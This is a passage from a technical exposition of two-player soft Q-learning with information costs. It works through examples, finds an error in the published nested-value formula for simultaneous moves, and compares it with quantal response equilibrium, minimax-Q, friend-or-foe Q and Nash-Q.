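The first figure is the player's average payoff plus a penalty for the opponent's divergence from its reference policy. If the player chooses row 1, an opponent with β_op = −1 would choose column 2 with probability 0.953, which gives the player −0.858 on average. The divergence is 0.502 nats, and a penalty of one unit per nat raises the total to −0.355.

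The two rows have nearly equal values, so the player barely departs from its reference policy and chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.078)) = 0.520. The soft value of the state is log(½e^(−0.355) + ½e^(−0.434)) = −0.394. Q_op is 1.355 for column 1 and 0.434 for column 2. With β_op = −1, the opponent prefers the lower value, so it chooses column 1 with probability 0.285.

With β_pl still at 1, other values of β_op give the following results.

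| β_op | Q_pl, row 1 | Q_pl, row 2 | Probability of row 1 | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | −1 | −1 | 0.500 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.355 | −0.434 | 0.520 | −0.394 |
| −0.1 | 0.388 | −0.050 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.281 |
| 0.1 | 0.612 | 0.050 | 0.637 | 0.370 |
| 1 | 1.355 | 0.434 | 0.715 | 0.997 |
| +∞ | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.620 |

Row 1 has the higher average, but its payoffs are further apart, so an adversary can exploit it more. Its lead over row 2 shrinks from 0.5 when the opponent acts at random to 0.078 at β_op = −1, and disappears against a perfect adversary.

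### Learning the Q-values

Algorithm 1 of Grau-Moya and colleagues learns the Q-table from play:

1. Fix the reference policies, β_pl, β_op and a learning rate α, and set every Q-value to 0.
2. In the current state, compute both policies from the current Q-table and draw one action from each.
3. Observe the reward R and the next state s′.
4. Compute V(s′) from the current Q-table with the nested formula, and update the entry for the joint action just taken:

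$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\big(R+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a,o)\big).$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the Q-values settle.

This is the G-learning update of Fox and colleagues, except that the table has an entry for each state and pair of actions, and V includes a second soft average. The two policies affect which entries the algorithm visits, but the target R + γV(s′) does not depend on the actions the agents take in s′.

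To illustrate one update, suppose the example matrix gives the rewards of a game with a single state that repeats after every move, with γ = 0.8. Suppose also that the current Q-values equal these rewards, and that the agents choose row 1 and column 1. The reward is 2 and the state's soft value is −0.394, so the target is 2 + 0.8 × (−0.394) = 1.685. With α = 0.5, the Q-value for this pair of actions moves halfway from 2 to the target, to 1.842, and the other three Q-values do not change.

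Recomputing the soft value with the new entry gives −0.398. The entry fell by 0.158, but the soft value fell by only 0.004, because the formula gives column 1 little weight when the player chooses row 1. If learning continues until every entry equals its target, the soft value reaches −0.394/(1 − 0.8) = −1.969. The Q-values are then the original rewards minus 1.575. Since every entry has fallen by the same amount, the player still chooses row 1 with probability 0.520.

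Computing V(s′) takes one exponential for each joint action and one for each of the player's actions, so the calculation is exact and quick when both agents have few actions. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, adopt the formulas to avoid the linear program that minimax Q-learning has to solve at every update. They add that, with fixed inverse temperatures, the method does not in general converge to a Nash equilibrium.

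The algorithm requires observations of both agents' actions and the reward. It also requires the value of β_op, which appears in Q_pl and therefore in every target. A designer who controls both agents can set β_op, but a player facing an unfamiliar opponent has to estimate it, and Grau-Moya and colleagues add a separate procedure for that.

### The argument for a unique value

The two definitions of the best soft value, V*_pl and V*_op, differ only in which optimisation comes first. If they gave different numbers, the two agents would disagree about the value of the game and could not share a single Q-table. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that the numbers are equal for every pair of inverse temperatures. Their proof first deals with one step of the game, then extends the result to the whole game.

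Given any guess V for the values of the next states, one step of the game is worth

$$f(\pi_{pl},\pi_{op},s,V)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{pl},\,o\sim\pi_{op}}\Big[R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a,o)V(s')\Big]-\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pl}\|\rho_{pl})-\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{op}\|\rho_{op}).$$

Two operators, B_pl and B_op, each turn the guess V into a new one. B_pl takes the maximum over π_pl of the extremum over π_op of f, and B_op reverses the order of the maximum and the extremum.

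Lemma 1 states that B_pl and B_op always give the same result. For an adversary, the proof shows that f is concave in π_pl and convex in π_op, so the order of optimisation does not matter. The expected payoff is linear in each policy when the other is fixed. The player's information cost then makes f concave in π_pl, and the opponent's KL term makes f convex in π_op because β_op is negative. For a partner, both operations are maximisations, so their order does not matter either.

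The lemma covers "any" real β_pl, but the proof assumes that the player's KL term is concave, which requires a positive β_pl. With a negative β_pl, the Boltzmann policy would minimise the payoff, while the formula would still have the player maximise it. Giving the player its own ext operator would fix the statement. The error has no practical effect, since β_pl is positive in every use of the method.

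By Theorem 1, the common operator, B, is a contraction with factor γ, like the one-agent soft Bellman operator. The proof uses the fact that the maxima of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, and likewise for minima. Applying this to the player's optimisation bounds the difference between the new values by the largest difference in Q_pl, and applying it to the opponent's bounds the difference in Q_pl by γ times the largest difference in V. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that older convergence theorems for games do not apply directly, because they assume rewards that do not depend on the policy, whereas here each agent's information cost does.

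A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and both V*_pl and V*_op are fixed points of B, so they are equal. This is Corollary 2, the claim that two-player stochastic games with soft Q-learning have a unique value.

The contraction clearly holds for the published algorithm's nested formula, because adding ε to every entry of the Q-table adds ε to each Q_pl and then to V, as in the one-agent case. But Lemma 1 concerns f, in which π_op is a single distribution that does not vary with the player's action. The lemma would apply to the algorithm only if the nested formula correctly solved the optimisation of f.

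Even when a game has a unique value, the policies that achieve it may not be unique. If two partners can earn the same best return in two different ways, they agree on the game's value but may still have to coordinate on which way to use.

### What the shared objective leaves out

The opponent's payoff is always R or −R, so the method does not cover general-sum games, in which each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used one such game, Coins, in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A selfish agent collects every coin to raise its own score and harms the other agent as a side effect. If R is the player's score, no value of β_op describes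 this agent, because an opponent that maximised or minimised R would care about a coin only for its effect on the player.

The information costs are shared too, so, oddly, an adversarial opponent's cost counts as a gain in the player's value. Suppose the player can choose between a sure payoff of −0.5 and a state in which it has only one action and the opponent picks between payoffs of 2 and −1. With β_op = −1, the second option has a higher soft value, −0.355 (row 1 of the example), but its expected payoff is −0.858. Even as β_pl goes to infinity, the player would choose the second option and lose more on average, because the objective adds the opponent's information cost of 0.502 to the player's value.

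That may be acceptable if the aim is to produce an opponent of adjustable strength. It is harder to defend as a description of a person, who wants to score points and gains nothing from the adversary's mental effort. With a partner, the bias is reversed, and the player avoids states in which its partner would have to work hard.

### Motive and competence in one number

The opponent tries to help the player when β_op is positive and to hinder it when β_op is negative, and it does either more effectively as the magnitude of β_op grows. When β_op is near zero, a partner and an adversary are hard to tell apart. In the example with β_pl = 1, an adversary with β_op = −0.1 chooses column 1 with probability 0.477, and a partner with β_op = 0.1 chooses it with probability 0.523. An observer who called the opponent a partner whenever it had chosen column 1 more than half the time would need nearly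 1,300 choices to be right 95% of the time. At β_op = −5 and 5 the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.990, so the observer would usually be right after a single choice.

For small values of β_op, the certainty equivalent is close to

$$Q_{pl}(s,a)\approx\text{mean}+\frac{\beta_{op}}{2}\times\text{variance},$$

where the mean and variance are those of Q(s,a,o) when the opponent follows its reference policy. The player's calculation therefore passes smoothly from a slight discount for a weak enemy to a slight bonus for a weak friend. This continuity lets a designer adjust the opponent gradually, but it also limits the kinds of opponent on offer. Starting from a strong adversary, the only way to reach a strong partner is through an opponent that acts at random. The scale has no place for a skilled opponent that is only mildly hostile.

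A second parameter for the strength of the opponent's motive would not solve this. Suppose the opponent's payoff is wR, where w runs from −1 for full hostility to 1 for full support, and its competence is a positive inverse temperature b. The opponent then maximises wR − KL/b. Dividing by w gives R − KL/(bw), so the opponent behaves exactly as if β_op were bw. As long as its payoff is a multiple of R, its behaviour depends only on this product. An expert with almost no interest in the result and a novice who badly wants the player to lose both have a β_op near zero, so they play alike.

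Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same ambiguity in zero-sum games whose rewards an observer has to infer. In these games, a very rational agent playing for low stakes looks the same as an irrational one playing for high stakes. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the overall scale of the rewards is known. If the assumed scale is twice the true one, the estimated temperature is also twice the true one. The 2018 method makes the same kind of assumption through the designer's choice of R, so an opponent who cares half as much about winning as R implies will seem half as rational.

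The sign is ambiguous in a similar way. Ortega and Braun note that αU = (−α)(−U), where α is the inverse temperature and U the utility. An agent skilled at minimising R therefore behaves like one that wants to maximise R but reliably picks the worst actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, so a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule it out. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing R in advance and interpreting a negative β_op as hostility. That is a reasonable convention in a video game, where everyone knows what counts as scoring.

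Motive and competence can be separated if the opponent has interests of its own. In the game Coins, McKee and colleagues varied the agent's motive by making it weigh its own reward against the other player's either selfishly or prosocially. They varied its competence by having the program override its chosen action with probability 0 or 0.5. In their first study, 101 people played with all four combinations. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents without overrides as more competent than the error-prone ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and preferred the error-prone selfish agent to the competent one.

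## Simultaneous moves and the regularised equilibrium

In the game that Grau-Moya and colleagues set out to solve, the two agents move simultaneously. The nested formula instead gives the value of a different game, in which the player moves first and the opponent sees the move before replying. The solution of the simultaneous game is a regularised equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by deviating once information penalties are included. It generally has no closed form, but a computer can find it by solving a small optimisation problem in each state.

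### Where the derivation goes wrong

Take a single state with known Q-values, and suppose that the player has settled on a policy π_pl. The opponent then looks for the extremum over π_op of

$$\sum_o \pi_{op}(o)\Big[\sum_a \pi_{pl}(a)\,Q(a,o)\Big]-\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{op}\,\|\,\rho_{op}).$$

The player's information cost does not depend on π_op, so it can wait. The square bracket is the average payoff when the opponent takes action o. This is the one-agent problem again, with these averages as the payoffs, so the result is a soft value:

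$$S(\pi_{pl})=\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\log\sum_o\rho_{op}(o)\exp\Big(\beta_{op}\sum_a\pi_{pl}(a)\,Q(a,o)\Big).$$

At the same point in their appendix, Grau-Moya and colleagues have

$$N(\pi_{pl})=\sum_a\pi_{pl}(a)\,\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\log\sum_o\rho_{op}(o)\exp\big(\beta_{op}\,Q(a,o)\big).$$

The average over the player's actions is inside the exponential in S but outside the logarithm in N. Deriving N requires optimising the opponent's policy separately for each of the player's actions. Guan and colleagues do this explicitly by writing the minimisation over π_op inside the sum over a. But an opponent that moves simultaneously has one policy for the state, not one for each action the player might take.

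In the earlier example, the player's payoffs were 2 and −1 in row 1 and −1 and 1 in row 2, with β_pl = 1 and β_op = −1. Under N, the opponent chooses column 2 with probability 0.953 against row 1, and column 1 with probability 0.881 against row 2. No single distribution over the columns gives both probabilities. With its published policy, the player would average −0.812 against an opponent that could see the row and reply in this way. In the regularised equilibrium, the player averages 0.196.

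The opponent's published policy has the same flaw with the roles reversed, because Q_op assumes that the player picks its row after seeing the column. Each agent therefore plans as if it moved first and the other saw its move, which cannot be true of both.

Guan and colleagues derive the soft value of a state twice, once from Q_pl and once from Q_op, and present the two expressions as the same number. In the example the first is −0.394. The second is

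$$-\log\big(\tfrac12e^{-1.355}+\tfrac12e^{-0.434}\big)=0.792.$$

These two values disagree, and both are wrong. The stated game has only one value, which is 0.220. No correction or defence of the formula seems to have been published. Savas and colleagues solve the simultaneous game correctly and cite the 2018 method, but do not mention that their solution differs from it.

### How far apart the values are

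Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials is convex in the exponents, so β_op·S ≤ β_op·N for every policy of the player. Dividing by a negative β_op reverses the inequality, so against an adversary S ≥ N. The player maximises one or the other minus its own information cost, and the larger function has the larger maximum. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers an opponent that moves first. In a zero-sum game, therefore,

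$$V_{\text{player first}}\ \le\ V_{\text{simultaneous}}\ \le\ V_{\text{opponent first}}.$$

The same ordering follows without algebra, because an agent that sees the other's move can ignore it and so cannot be worse off for seeing it.

For the example matrix, with β_pl = β and β_op = −β, the three values are as follows.

| β | Player first | Simultaneous | Opponent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.327 |
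| 1 | −0.394 | 0.220 | 0.792 |
| 10 | −0.931 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The values spread out as the agents improve, since a better agent makes more use of what it sees. For small β, the gap between the first two is about β/2 times the variance of the part of the payoff that depends on the combination of actions and not on either action alone. In the example, that variance is 1.5625 when both agents act uniformly, so the predicted gap at β = 0.1 is 0.078, which matches the table. If every payoff is a term for the player's action plus a term for the opponent's, the variance is zero and all three values are equal at every β. The error may therefore be small in a game such as Pong, where the two agents' moves in a single frame barely interact, but Grau-Moya and colleagues did not measure it.

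The policies also change. At β = 1, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.489 for row 1 and 0.391 for column 1, whereas the published formulas give 0.520 and 0.285. The published policies give a value of 0.226 under the stated objective, which is close to the correct value, but they are not an equilibrium. If only one side changed its policy, the player could raise this value by 0.053 and the opponent could lower it by 0.011.

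The difference is larger in the two-by-two grid game from the beginning, because each collision feeds any error in the starting value back into itself. The results for β_pl = 5, β_op = −5 and γ = 0.8 are:

| | Published formulas | Regularised equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the starting position | 0.69 | 1.91 |
| Player goes top-left | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Opponent goes top-left | 0.99 | 0.80 |
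| Player's expected return | 1.67 | 1.85 |

An opponent that sees the player's move can nearly always block it, so the nested formula values the start as if the two would collide repeatedly. Both cells then appear hopeless, and the player has no reason to prefer either. The opponent plans as if the player could see its move, so it guards the larger prize almost every time and leaves the smaller one open.

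### Which of the published claims survive

Lemma 1, the claim that the order of optimisation does not matter, holds for the stated objective as long as β_pl is positive. The exact operator, which solves the simultaneous game in every state, is also a contraction, by the same argument as for one agent. Two-player games with information costs therefore have a unique value, as Grau-Moya and colleagues say.

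The step from that value to the closed-form policies and the nested formula fails. The contraction proof makes the same error when it replaces the opponent's optimisation with Q_pl. It therefore shows that the player-first operator contracts, which is true but is a different result. The opponent-first operator also contracts, but to a different fixed point. In a repeated one-state game with the example matrix as rewards and γ = 0.8, the player-first operator converges to −1.97, the opponent-first operator to 3.96, and the exact operator to 1.10.

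Algorithm 1 uses the player-first formula in every target, so its learned values converge to the first of these numbers. Grau-Moya and colleagues tracked the Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and its target, during training in their grid. A Bellman error that shrinks to zero is evidence that the algorithm has converged, but the error would also shrink to zero with a wrong operator, as long as that operator contracts. Their finding that the player's reward can be tuned through the two inverse temperatures is better supported, because it describes how the published policies behaved and does not depend on the derivation.

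### Partners who cannot coordinate

With a positive β_op, dividing by β_op leaves Jensen's inequality as it was, so S ≤ N and the nested formula overstates what partners can achieve. Suppose each of two partners presses one of two buttons, and they earn 1 if they press the same one and 0 otherwise. Both have an inverse temperature of 5 and a uniform reference policy. Each of the player's actions then has the certainty equivalent

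$$\tfrac15\log\big(\tfrac12e^{5}+\tfrac12\big)=0.863.$$

The two actions have equal value, so the published policy is uniform for both partners, and the nested formula gives the game a value of 0.863. But partners who press buttons at random match half the time, so they earn 0.5, with no information cost.

The players can do much better if both press the first button with probability 0.993, which makes them match 98.6% of the time. Each policy then diverges from its reference by 0.651 nats. Subtracting both players' penalties, at 0.2 per nat, leaves 0.726, which is the true optimum.

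The figure of 0.863 belongs to a single agent that controls both buttons. When the two inverse temperatures are equal, the nested formula reduces to

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{a,o}\rho_{pl}(a)\,\rho_{op}(o)\,e^{\beta Q(a,o)},$$

the one-agent soft value over joint actions. Such an agent would choose each of the two matching pairs with probability 0.497 and almost never a mismatch. Considered separately, each button in its plan is a fair coin toss, and the published formulas hand these separate probabilities to the two partners. All the coordination was in the correlation between the buttons, which independent partners cannot reproduce.

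The uniform pair is nonetheless a regularised equilibrium. If one partner presses at random, either button earns the other 0.5, so the other has no reason to leave its default. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) covers a class of games that includes this one. In a potential game, a single function gives the effect of any agent's policy change on that agent's own payoff, and the paper adds every agent's entropy to this function. In a team game, the function is the shared reward. With β = 5, the button game has three equilibria: one for each button, and the uniform pair. The uniform pair is the worst of the three, and a small joint move towards either button improves on it.

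When β ≤ 2, the uniform pair is the only equilibrium and also the best pair of policies. The published policies are then correct, but the value is still wrong. At β = 2, the nested formula gives 0.717, but the partners earn 0.5.

### When the agents take turns

If the opponent sees the player's action before replying, as in the decision trees of Ortega and Braun, it can have a separate policy for each action. N is then the right expression, and the nested formula solves the stated objective exactly.

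The published algorithm also gives the right answer if the states encode whose turn it is. In a board game, for example, each position can be treated as a state in which the agent to move chooses an action and the other has a single dummy action. When either agent has only one action, S and N are equal, so no correction is needed, however large the inverse temperatures are.

Even with alternating moves, the nested formula differs from the agent quantal response equilibrium, the usual model of error-prone play. In that model, introduced in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), an agent responds noisily at each decision to the payoffs it expects from there on. In the example with the player moving first, the player's average payoff after the opponent's reply is −0.858 for row 1 and −0.762 for row 2. A player that compared these payoffs at β_pl = 1 would choose row 1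 with probability 0.476. Under the nested formula, the probability is 0.520, because the shared objective counts the opponent's information cost as a gain for the player, and the opponent departs further from its default against row 1.

Instead of choosing noisily at every decision, an agent could choose noisily once among complete plans for the whole game. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this generally gives a different equilibrium. Converting a sequential game into a single large matrix can therefore change how boundedly rational agents play it.

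### Quantal response equilibrium

In the simultaneous game, each agent's best policy against the other's fixed policy is a Boltzmann policy over average payoffs. The regularised equilibrium is a pair that satisfies both conditions at once:

$$\pi_{pl}(a)\propto\rho_{pl}(a)\exp\Big(\beta_{pl}\sum_o\pi_{op}(o)\,Q(a,o)\Big),$$

$$\pi_{op}(o)\propto\rho_{op}(o)\exp\Big(\beta_{op}\sum_a\pi_{pl}(a)\,Q(a,o)\Big).$$

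Each policy appears in the other's formula, so there is no closed form like the published one. In the example, the player's probability of choosing row 1 (0.489) depends on the opponent's probability of choosing column 1 (0.391), and vice versa.

With uniform reference policies, the regularised equilibrium is the "logit" form of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a concept from economics. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) used statistical models of how people choose between options to analyse games. Their players respond to expected payoffs with some error and expect the other players to do the same. A QRE is a fixed point of this process, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists.

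Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe QRE as replacing best responses with "better responses". A player may make any mistake, but makes those that lose more payoff less often, and its beliefs about the other player match what the other player does. The logit rule is one of several that fit this description. Luce's older rule, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to its payoff, works only for positive payoffs, and its predictions change if one adds the same amount to every payoff. The logit rule has neither problem, which matters in a stochastic game because discounted future value often adds a constant to every payoff in a stage game.

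Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, states a result that connects the KL description with the economists' description. In any finite game, a logit QRE at temperature τ is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent's payoff includes τ times the entropy of its own policy. In a one-shot game, including the other agent's information cost in an agent's payoff does not change the policies, because the agent cannot affect that cost.

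In zero-sum games the regularised equilibrium is unique, even where the game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose there were two equilibria, (π, μ) and (π′, μ′), with π for the player and μ for the opponent. Take logarithms of the player's two policies, subtract one from the other, multiply by π − π′ and sum over the actions. The normalising constants drop out and leave

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi')+\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\big]=\sum_{a,o}(\pi-\pi')(a)\,Q(a,o)\,(\mu-\mu')(o).$$

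For the opponent, the same steps give the corresponding expression with 1/|β_op| on the left and a minus sign on the right. Adding the two equations makes the right-hand side zero. The left-hand side is a sum of KL divergences with positive weights, so each divergence must be zero and the two equilibria are the same. With a partner, the right-hand sides have the same sign and do not cancel, so the argument does not rule out multiple equilibria, such as the three in the button game. Ma proves uniqueness for a wider class of games, in which any number of agents interact in pairs and all their payoffs sum to zero.

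The uniqueness of the QRE is useful for inferring a game's payoffs from how people play it, which was the aim of Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) in *What Game Are We Playing?*. They found Nash equilibrium a poor basis for this because a zero-sum game may have several equilibria, a small change in the payoffs can change the policies abruptly, and an equilibrium often gives some actions zero probability. The QRE of a zero-sum game is unique, changes smoothly with the payoffs, and gives every action positive probability.

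In games with many states, authors use the same name for slightly different equilibria. Virk and colleagues, like Savas and colleagues, include both agents' entropy terms in the value of each state. Ma passes only the expected payoff back from each stage to the one before, so agents respond noisily now but attach no value to their own or anyone else's later randomness. Ma's games have a fixed last stage, and working backwards from it gives one equilibrium at every stage. Leaving out the entropy terms is riskier in a discounted game with no last stage, because averaging payoffs in this way can give more than one fixed point even for a single agent.

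### Computing the equilibrium

Letting the agents reply to each other in turn does not always lead to the equilibrium. In the example, if the player starts by choosing row 1 half the time, the opponent replies with the Boltzmann policy for that, the player replies to the opponent, and so on. The player's probability of choosing row 1 swings more and more widely until it alternates between about 0.85 and 0.18, and it never settles at the equilibrium value of 0.489.

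Savas and colleagues avoid the problem by eliminating the opponent. Because S already contains the opponent's best reply, the player's whole problem in one state is

$$V=\max_{\pi_{pl}}\Big\{S(\pi_{pl})-\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pl}\,\|\,\rho_{pl})\Big\}.$$

(They use entropy in place of KL divergence, and a positive parameter for the minimising agent.) For a zero-sum game the expression in braces is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which standard convex optimisation software can find. The opponent's policy then follows from its Boltzmann formula. In the example the player's policy is one number, so the peak is easy to check by hand. The expression equals 0.180 if the player chooses row 1 with probability 0.4, 0.220 if the probability is 0.489, and 0.215 at the published value of 0.520.

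The two agents can have different inverse temperatures. Savas and colleagues present this as their main theoretical difference from the standard work on QRE, where both agents have the same one. The programme also works if one agent is perfectly rational, but the equilibrium policies may then not be unique.

The same reduction appears in *Accelerated nonlinear primal-dual hybrid gradient methods with applications to supervised machine learning* (2021), which uses matrix games with entropy terms to test general optimisation algorithms. There too, the average payoff is inside the exponential. Ling and colleagues instead keep both policies in the problem and apply Newton's method to the equilibrium conditions. Each step solves a linear system with one unknown for each action of each agent, plus two more. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021)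 presents methods for finding the QRE without requiring either agent to know the payoff matrix or see the other's actions.

For a game with a fixed number of stages, the algorithm of Savas and colleagues works backwards:

1. Set the value of each state after the last stage to its final payoff.
2. For the stage before, fill in the stage game of every state with rewards plus next-state values.
3. Solve the convex programme in each state, and record the value and the two policies.
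4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first stage.

For a discounted game, the loop starts from any guess of the values and repeats until the values stop changing. Savas and colleagues prove that the loop is a contraction and that its fixed point is the value of the game. If the player uses the policy from the fixed point in every state, its total is at least that value against any opponent, and the opponent has a matching guarantee.

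The proof also covers agents that remember the whole course of play. Such an agent gains nothing by conditioning its choices on the past. A policy that depends only on the current state can choose each action in that state as often as the agent does, so the expected payoffs are the same. The entropy term is no worse, because conditioning on more information cannot increase entropy.

The correct method loses the main attraction of the published one, its quick updates, because computing the exact value requires solving an optimisation problem for each state in every round. Each problem is small when the agents have only a few actions, but a learning algorithm may have to solve millions of them.

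### A wall that is not on the map

Savas and colleagues tested their equilibrium policies on a pursuit in a 5×5 grid with walls. The first agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 if the second catches it on the way. Both can move in four directions or stay put, and γ is 0.8. Under optimal play on the map that both agents have, the first agent heads straight for the goal and always gets there before its pursuer.

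Savas and colleagues then added a wall, unknown to either agent, between the first agent and the goal. If the first agent follows its optimal policy for the original map, it now walks into the wall forever and never wins. They computed nine other policies for it on the original map, setting both inverse temperatures to the same value β, a whole number from 2 to 10. The pursuer always followed its optimal policy for the original map. At β = 6, the first agent got round the hidden wall and won about 20% of the time. On the original map, this policy lowered its chance of winning by about 15%. When the hidden wall was in a different cell, the same policy won about 80% of the time. Below β = 4, the extra randomness did more harm than good.

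The experiment supports the modest claim that some randomness protects an agent against a mistake in its map. Savas and colleagues recommend β = 6 after seeing how each value performed in the changed grids, but an agent that does not know where its map is wrong could not choose β that way. The pursuer also did not play its strategy from the regularised equilibrium. Savas and colleagues did not test an optimal policy with a few random moves mixed in, which would sometimes get round the wall too, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the equilibrium and how much from randomness of any kind.

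## Comparison with minimax, friend-or-foe and Nash Q-learning

Q-learning methods for two-agent games all use much the same update. When a joint action in state s leads to a reward R and a next state s′, the algorithm moves one table entry towards a target:

$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\big(R+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}[Q(s')]-Q(s,a,o)\big).$$

Here Q(s′) is the stage game at the next state, and val is the rule that turns it into a single number. The methods differ in this rule. With one agent, val is the maximum, but with two it depends on the other agent's objective and how well that agent chooses its actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that there is no canonical multi-agent Bellman operator.

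### Minimax-Q

Littman's minimax-Q uses the minimax value, the most the player can guarantee. The algorithm finds it with a linear programme, which chooses a policy π and a number v so as to

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s',a,o)\ge v\ \text{ for every } o,\qquad \sum_a\pi(a)=1,\quad \pi(a)\ge0.$$

The first set of constraints requires the policy's expected payoff to be at least v against each of the opponent's actions. In the running example, the payoffs are (2, −1) in row 1 and (−1, 1) in row 2. A player that chooses row 1 with probability p has an expected payoff of 3p − 1 against column 1 and 1 − 2p against column 2. The smaller of the two is highest at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2.

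In minimax Q-learning, the player has to observe the opponent's actions but doesn't need to estimate the opponent's skill, because the guarantee holds against any opponent. The drawback is that the player must solve a linear programme at every update. Littman thought approximate solutions might be enough, since the programmes change slowly during learning. Guan and colleagues consider the method infeasible for large games.

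Changing every entry of a matrix by at most ε changes its minimax value by at most ε, so the operator is a contraction with factor γ. Littman's 1994 paper did not prove that the learning algorithm converges, and Garrido-Merchán credits that proof to a later analysis by Szepesvári and Littman. The proof requires the agents to keep trying every joint action in every state, and the learning rate to shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

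Littman tested minimax-Q on the small soccer game described earlier. Four agents trained for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions. With each method, one agent trained against random play and the other against a learner of the same kind. Littman then fixed each policy and trained a new Q-learning "challenger" to beat it.

| Method and training opponent | Games finished against random play | Won against random play | Won against its challenger |
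|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random | 6,500 | 99.3% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 7,200 | 99.3% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random | 11,300 | 99.4% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 8,600 | 99.5% | 0% |

The game is fair, so an optimal policy would break even against any challenger. The minimax-Q agents did worse than that because they had not fully converged. The Q-learning agents never scored against their challengers, because Q-learning searches for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. This weakness had not shown up in games against random opponents.

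### Friend-or-foe Q

Some opponents are not adversaries. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, introduced a method in which the designer declares each other agent a friend or a foe. For a foe, val is the minimax value of the player's own payoffs. For a friend, it is the highest entry in the player's table:

$$\mathrm{val}[Q(s')]=\max_{a,o}Q(s',a,o).$$

In the example matrix, the state is worth 0.2 under Foe-Q and 2 under Friend-Q. Friend-Q needs only one pass through the table. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (Bab and Brafman, 2008) uses Friend-Q for games in which both agents receive the same reward, and Foe-Q for games in which their rewards add up to a constant.

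Both rules give contractions, so the learned values converge whatever the other agent's real aims are, though possibly to the wrong ones. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) points out that the method reaches Nash equilibria only in restricted settings. Friend-Q also credits the player with the value of the best joint action without ensuring that the partner will play its part, as in the button game from the previous section.

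### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, dropped the assumption that the agents' interests are either identical or opposed. The learner keeps a Q-table for each agent, which requires it to observe the other agent's rewards as well as its actions. At the next state it computes a Nash equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) of the two tables and gives each agent i its expected payoff there:

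$$\mathrm{val}_i[Q(s')]=\sum_{a,o}\sigma_1(a)\,\sigma_2(o)\,Q_i(s',a,o).$$

Nash Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of a Nash equilibrium at the next state. In a zero-sum game this is the minimax value, and with one agent it is the maximum over its actions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) adapts the update to deep learning for the board game Diplomacy, storing values of states instead of values of joint actions.

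In a general-sum game, finding the equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that no fast method is known that works for every game. There may also be several equilibria to choose from. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Garrido-Merchán gives these payoffs, with the player's first:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
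| Player swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves while the other goes straight, and in the third, each swerves with probability 2/3. The state is worth 2, 7 or 4.67 to a driver, depending on the equilibrium. If each learner selects the equilibrium with its own highest payoff, both will value the state at 7, but no equilibrium gives both drivers 7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that learners that select different equilibria can fail to converge. Friend-Q also gives each driver 7, while Foe-Q gives each 2.

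Chicken is a better example of why the choice of rule matters than the game Garrido-Merchán uses. The payoffs in that game always sum to 9, so minimax-Q applies and gives the same value as Nash-Q.

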